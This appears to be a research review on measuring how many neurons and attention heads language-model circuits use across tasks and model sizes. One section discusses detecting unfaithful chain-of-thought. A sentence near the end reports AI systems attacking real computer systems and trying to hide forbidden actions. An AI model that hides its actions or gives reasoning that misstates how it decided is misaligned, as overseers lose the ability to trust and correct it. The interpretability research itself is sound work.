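Li and Subramani keep every unit that appears in at least a chosen share of a task's example circuits, usually 50%. When they raised this threshold to 100%, the recurring heads and MLP blocks covered only 38.5% of an average example's circuit. Neurons were much more sensitive to the threshold. At 75%, the recurring neurons covered less than 2% of an example's circuit, and at 85%, almost none. Necessity also fell, from about 51 points at 50% to between 5 and 19 points at 85%.

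The right share depends on what we want to measure. Suppose a task has 100 prompts and each prompt's circuit has 200 neurons. The same 20 neurons appear every time, and the other 180 appear on that prompt only. The task then has three possible sizes:

- 20 neurons recur on every prompt.
- 200 neurons are in use on any one prompt.
- 20 + 100 × 180 = 18,020 neurons are in use on at least one prompt.

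The figure of 20 describes the reusable module, while 18,020 is closest to the capacity the task occupies. However, the larger figure would keep growing as researchers added prompts, and it would include any neuron selected by mistake because of a noisy score. If researchers plot this total against the number of prompts and the curve levels off, the count is probably nearly complete.

Li and Subramani also followed OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through training. Reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, so researchers who compare the sizes of recurring circuits should use models at similar stages of training.

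### Fixing the sufficiency level

The six "an" neurons show how much the sufficiency level matters. They have only 64 subsets, and Shilov and colleagues tested all of them. For each subset, they removed the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except the four always-on ones, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer, so its layer number identifies it.

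| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

If we accept a divergence of up to 0.7, the circuit has one neuron. If we accept only 0.1, it has two, and the other four lower the divergence by just 0.01. If we count only individually necessary neurons, it has none, because the model can do without any one of them. Removing even the neuron in layer 14, which has the largest effect when it is the only one left, from the full group changes almost nothing.

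Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raises the divergence from 0.06 to 0.65, while removing either one alone raises it by at most 0.01. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other.

For a circuit like this, it would make sense to report the sizes of both the smallest set of neurons sufficient for the behaviour (here, two at a limit of 0.1) and the full set that contributes to it (six). The full set shows how much room the behaviour occupies, because backup neurons still take up room even if the model could do without them on these prompts.

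The experiment used only 100 prompts, and the group had already passed the tests on all of them, so the result may overstate how well two neurons would do on other prompts ending in "an". Not every group has redundant neurons. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Attention heads can be redundant in the same way. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories mixed with passages that state a secret code and later prompt the model to repeat it. Removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy on the code from 84% to 15%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the same heads one at a time caused drops of 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, which add up to 37. Testing each head separately and adding up the effects would therefore miss almost half of their combined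 effect.

Testing every subset is possible only for tiny groups. The 28 addition neurons have about 268 million subsets, so for most circuits researchers have to add units in order of their scores until the circuit reaches the chosen level. This gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit, because a different selection might reach the same level with fewer units.

### Counting neurons, layers and parameters

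A single count doesn't show what kinds of resources a circuit uses. The table gives sizes for some of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The parameter counts assume 12,288 parameters per neuron.

| Function | Neurons | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make "fraction" less likely | 2 | 1 | 25,000 |
| Promote words that begin with a vowel after "an" | 6 | 6 | 74,000 |
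| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | 4 | 86,000 |
| Add | 8 | 2 | 98,000 |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 | 111,000 |
| Complete closing tags in HTML | 17 | 13 | 209,000 |
| Close parentheses | 32 | 8 | 393,000 |
| Multiply | 42 | 4 | 516,000 |

Multiplication uses the most neurons but only four layers. Completing HTML tags uses fewer than half as many neurons but more than three times as many layers. The most common kind of group is smaller than most of these, with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers.

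Neurons with different functions also tend to be in different layers. Neurons that complete split words are most common in layer 0, with a smaller peak around layers 15 to 17. Neurons for retrieval and computation are most common around layers 17 to 22, and neurons that promote or suppress particular words are concentrated in the last layers the search covered.

These sizes are easier to compare than most because they come from the same model, method and tests. But they are the sizes of whole groups that passed the tests, not of the smallest subsets that would pass. They also leave out the attention heads. For example, the copying group may work alongside induction heads, but Shilov and colleagues didn't test this.

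### Dividing shared neurons between tasks

Suppose task A uses 200 neurons and task B uses 150, and 50 of these are the same neurons. The two tasks together use 300 neurons, not 350. There are several ways to divide them:

| Rule | Task A | Task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count shared neurons in full for both | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Divide shared neurons equally | 175 | 125 | 300 |
| Divide shared neurons by attribution, 3 to 1 | 187.5 | 112.5 | 300 |
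| Leave shared neurons out | 150 | 100 | 250 |

Equal division gives each task 25 of the shared neurons. It is simple, but it treats a neuron that is vital to A and marginal to B as if it served both equally. Division by attribution splits the neurons in proportion to their scores from the traces. If the shared neurons matter three times as much to A as to B, A gets 37.5 of them and B gets 12.5.

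Attribution scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because each measures an effect on that task's own output. A reasonable fix is to divide each task's scores by their total, then compare a neuron's share of the total for task A with its share for task B. The result would still depend on the attribution method, because EAP-IG and RelP often identify different units as important.

Both kinds of division also depend on which tasks researchers include. If they add a third task that uses the same 50 neurons, equal division lowers A from 175 to about 167 and B from 125 to about 117, although the model has not changed. With only two tasks, the counts that leave out shared neurons have a clearer meaning, because if the model no longer had to do A, it could reuse 150 neurons without affecting B. It seems best to report the separate and shared counts (150 for A alone, 100 for B alone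 and 50 shared) and treat any division as just a convenient way to add up totals.

### Random sets and repeated runs

Researchers need many random sets for comparison. In Pythia 1B, Xu studied 11 heads involved in continuing repeated sequences and compared them with 11 random heads from the same layers. Removing the random heads should have had little effect, but it raised accuracy on the sequences from 4% to 36%. Removing each of eight other random sets gave accuracies from under 1% to 28%, with an average of 8%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy stayed close to normal whichever random set was removed.

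Random sets are also hard to match to a circuit that contains most of the units of one type. If a circuit contains 20 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, only six remain outside it, so no non-overlapping set can have the same mix of blocks and heads.

Researchers can get a range for the size of the circuit by resampling the prompts, provided they hold the sufficiency level fixed and let the size vary. Studies that fix the size in advance, such as the one by Geng and colleagues, can't supply this range.

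Results from Xu's small model hint that a module's size may vary less between training runs than the units in it. Xu trained the model six times from different random starting points and looked for heads whose output became much more varied across prompts as the model learned to repeat the code. The search found different heads in each run, but always four to six.

One run suggests that these counts can be too low. The search found four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. But removing four heads in the first layer instead, which the search had found only in another run, lowered it to 25%. The circuit in that run therefore seems to have at least eight heads.

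### What constant shares would predict

The resource model predicts that each task's allocation grows in proportion to the network's width. In the invented example, equal division gives A 175 neurons and B 125. A network twice as wide should use 350 for A and 250 for B. If modules keep a fixed size, as in the quantization model, the wider network should still use 175 and 125.

The ratio of A to B is 1.4 under both theories, so measuring only the ratio can't distinguish them. Researchers would also have to measure each task's share of all the neurons in the network. A result of 175 and 125 neurons in the wider network would refute constant shares, even though the ratio had stayed the same. So would 350 and 125, because A would have doubled while B had not grown. Either conclusion requires a measurement error well below the difference in question. For example, if repeated runs gave A between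 300 and 400 neurons, they would rule out 175.

The choice of sufficiency level could accidentally determine the result. According to the resource model, A's loss halves when its neurons double. If researchers accept any circuit in the wide network that performs as well as the small network did, about half of A's 350 neurons might be enough, and A would seem not to have grown. To avoid this, they should require each circuit to preserve the same proportion of its own model's performance.

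A good test would also use networks that differ only in width, trained on the same data from several random starting points. The published comparisons of circuit size don't meet all of these conditions.

### Induction circuits in models of different sizes

Xu measured the induction circuit in models ranging from one with 124 million parameters to OLMoE, a mixture of experts that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if it attended to the right earlier position at least 50 times as strongly as it would with evenly spread attention. Xu then removed all of these heads and checked whether the model could still continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

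| Model | Attention heads | Heads in the induction circuit | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 144 | 3 to 6 | 2.1 to 4.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

Xu concludes that the circuit stays small as models grow. The table shows that a billion-parameter model can perform induction with very few heads, but it is weak evidence about whether the circuit uses a constant share of a model's heads. Based on GPT-2's 3 to 6 heads, a constant share would predict 8 to 16 in Pythia 410M, which is consistent with the measured 11, but 5 to 11 in OLMo 1B, which is more than the measured 3.

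The number of heads found depends as much on the threshold as on the model. In Pythia 1B, three heads pass a 50-fold threshold, and removing them eliminates 94% of the model's accuracy. Six heads pass a 30-fold threshold and 11 pass a 10-fold threshold, and removing these sets eliminates 99% and 100% of the accuracy, respectively. Changing the threshold for one model can therefore produce the entire range of sizes in the table. In OLMo 1B, two heads account for 95% of the accuracy.

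The comparison also depends on whether we count heads or dimensions. Pythia 1B has a third as many heads as Pythia 410M, but each has 256 dimensions instead of 64. Three heads in Pythia 1B therefore have 768 dimensions in total, slightly more than the 704 of the 11 heads in Pythia 410M.

The models in the 1-billion class also did very badly at the task even with their circuits intact. OLMo 1B correctly continued about 20 of the 2,000 sequences (1%), and only one after its circuit was removed. In OLMoE, removing the four heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%, so most of the drop wasn't specific to the circuit.

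Xu also reports that 17 to 19% of heads do some identifiable specialised job in GPT-2 124M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. The method nearly guarantees similar shares, so this result gives little support for a constant share. Xu examined only the top 30 of 144 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 of 384 in the largest, which capped the share at 20.8% in all three. Between 81% and 93% of the examined heads had an identifiable job, so every share was close to that cap.

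A separate count avoids this problem by comparing each head's attention with its attention to random positions. The share was about 18% in both Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but 26% in Pythia 1B, 5% in OLMo 1B and 27% in OLMoE, so it varies across models, even within the Pythia family.

### Architecture and the number of heads

The design of the attention layers may matter more than the size of the model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every head has its own key and value matrices. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share these matrices to save memory. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to lower each model's performance by 80%.

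| Model | Attention heads | Task with two people | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

On induction and factual recall, the difference between the families is much larger than the differences within them. Venkatesh attributes this gap to grouped-query attention, because disturbing one shared set of key and value matrices affects every head that uses it. This is plausible, but the two families also differ in training data and tokenizer. The factual recall tests also used different questions and formats, with 84 sentences for Pythia to complete and 230 direct questions for Qwen2.5.

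A low count in this table could reflect a component that many circuits share rather than a small circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both the task with two people and factual recall is in the first layer. Removing all the heads in that layer lowers accuracy on facts to 2% in the 1.5B model and 5% in the 7B model. A first-layer head could be essential to almost everything, like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues excluded from their search, in which case counting it as the whole circuit for facts would be a mistake. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from a middle layer does no damage, but this doesn't test whether the first-layer head is specific to the task.

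The counts also depend on which facts researchers test. The table's figures are for facts that every model in a family gets right. When Venkatesh instead tested each model on all the facts it got right, the count for Pythia 6.9B fell from 93 to 4. The paper gives inconsistent counts for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The results table lists one head, but the text lists eight and describes the drop to one in larger models as a sudden transition.

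Comparing two Qwen2.5 models comes close to testing whether the induction circuit takes up a constant share of a model's heads. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the 7B model has 28 heads per layer instead of 12. With a constant share, the circuit would grow from 6 heads to 14, but it stays at 6. In Pythia, the total number of heads grows 2.7-fold between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, while the number in the induction circuit grows only 1.3-fold.

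Both results suggest that modules grow more slowly than the network. They don't refute the resource model, though, because that model is about neurons, not heads. The results also count the heads that must be disabled to break a behaviour, which can be fewer than the heads that contribute to it if the circuit has a bottleneck.

### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the choice between "a" and "an" before a planned word such as "accountant". All five did well when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

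The number of active planning features varied with performance. The smallest models seldom had any. The 4B and 8B models had far fewer when they failed than when they succeeded, and the 14B model had many in both cases. The share of the graph's total influence that passed through planning features was never large, but on prompts that called for "an", it tended to be higher when the model was right.

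These results fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that a narrow network may allocate no capacity to a rare task. They can't show what happens to a task that both a small and a large model have learned. Each model has its own transcoders, so feature counts from different models aren't comparable. Shares of influence on one output also don't measure how much of the model's capacity is used.

The smaller models may also lack only part of what the task requires. On a related task about how many dogs are left, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the right number but failed to use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Counting the features that represent the answer would not reveal this failure.

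### Graphs as predictors of unfaithful reasoning

A measure of circuit size would be more convincing if it predicted something about a model's behaviour that simpler measures do not. The closest existing work uses the structure of attribution graphs to judge a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, even if it looks sensible.

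*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called CIE-Scorer. Tracing every token of a long chain of thought would take too much computation, so the method chooses a few tokens in each sentence. It gives priority to tokens where the model's prediction was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the rest of the sentence or what the model predicted next. It then traces a small circuit for each sentence, starting from the last chosen token and keeping only features at the chosen positions.

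A neural network compresses each circuit into a list of numbers. These lists form one graph of the whole chain of thought, with a node for each sentence. A second graph has the same nodes but describes each sentence by the model's average activity in one middle layer. The score is a distance between the two graphs, based on the contents of the nodes and the connections between them. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

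On four datasets from FaithCoT-Bench, CIE-Scorer did better than the existing detectors Shen and colleagues compared it with. They also cite earlier work that predicted whether the reasoning was correct by training classifiers on the shape of the circuit behind each step, but that work handled only short chains of thought.

So traced graphs seem to contain some useful information about reasoning, but it is harder to say how much of it comes from the circuits. Both graphs that CIE-Scorer compares come from the model's internal activity, and the labels depend on observable signs of unfaithfulness because nobody can check them against the model's true reasoning. The score also doesn't measure resources, since the distance between the graphs could change a great deal while a circuit stays the same size, or change little when the circuit doubles.

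Researchers could test size directly by counting the units behind each step and checking whether the count helps predict errors. The right baselines would be simple measures that don't need a trace, such as the step's length and the model's confidence in its answer. If harder problems lead to longer text, a count that includes every token position would rise with length and might seem to predict errors for that reason alone.

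### Who still wants a complete account

Measuring how a model divides all its resources would require explaining most of its modules, and the large laboratories have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. They didn't rule out that it could work with more time or argue that others should stop trying.

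Part of their reasoning applies to any attempt to measure circuits. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. According to Smith and colleagues, it was unclear what an improvement in those scores meant. They learned more from tasks with a definite outcome. For example, they tested their prediction that classifiers built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false. A measure of resource use could also improve without anyone knowing what the improvement means, if nobody checks it against anything outside the traces.

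Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction a year later. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Lindsey, it also does some basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so relying on what they write is riskier. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to know why.

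Goodfire is still looking for broad accounts of how models work. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work there, want a decomposition based on how the model divides its computation instead of on a list of human tasks. The group includes Lucius Bushnaq, the first author of the study on parameter decomposition.

Shilov and colleagues also suggest why some behaviours use small groups of neurons and others don't. Reserving neurons for one function leaves less capacity for others, so it may be worthwhile only for functions that the model uses often and must perform exactly, such as grammatical agreement or closing parentheses. They haven't tested this idea, and their search finds frequent behaviours more easily anyway. A fair test would use the same number of prompts for common and rare behaviours, then compare how many neurons each behaviour requires at the same sufficiency level.
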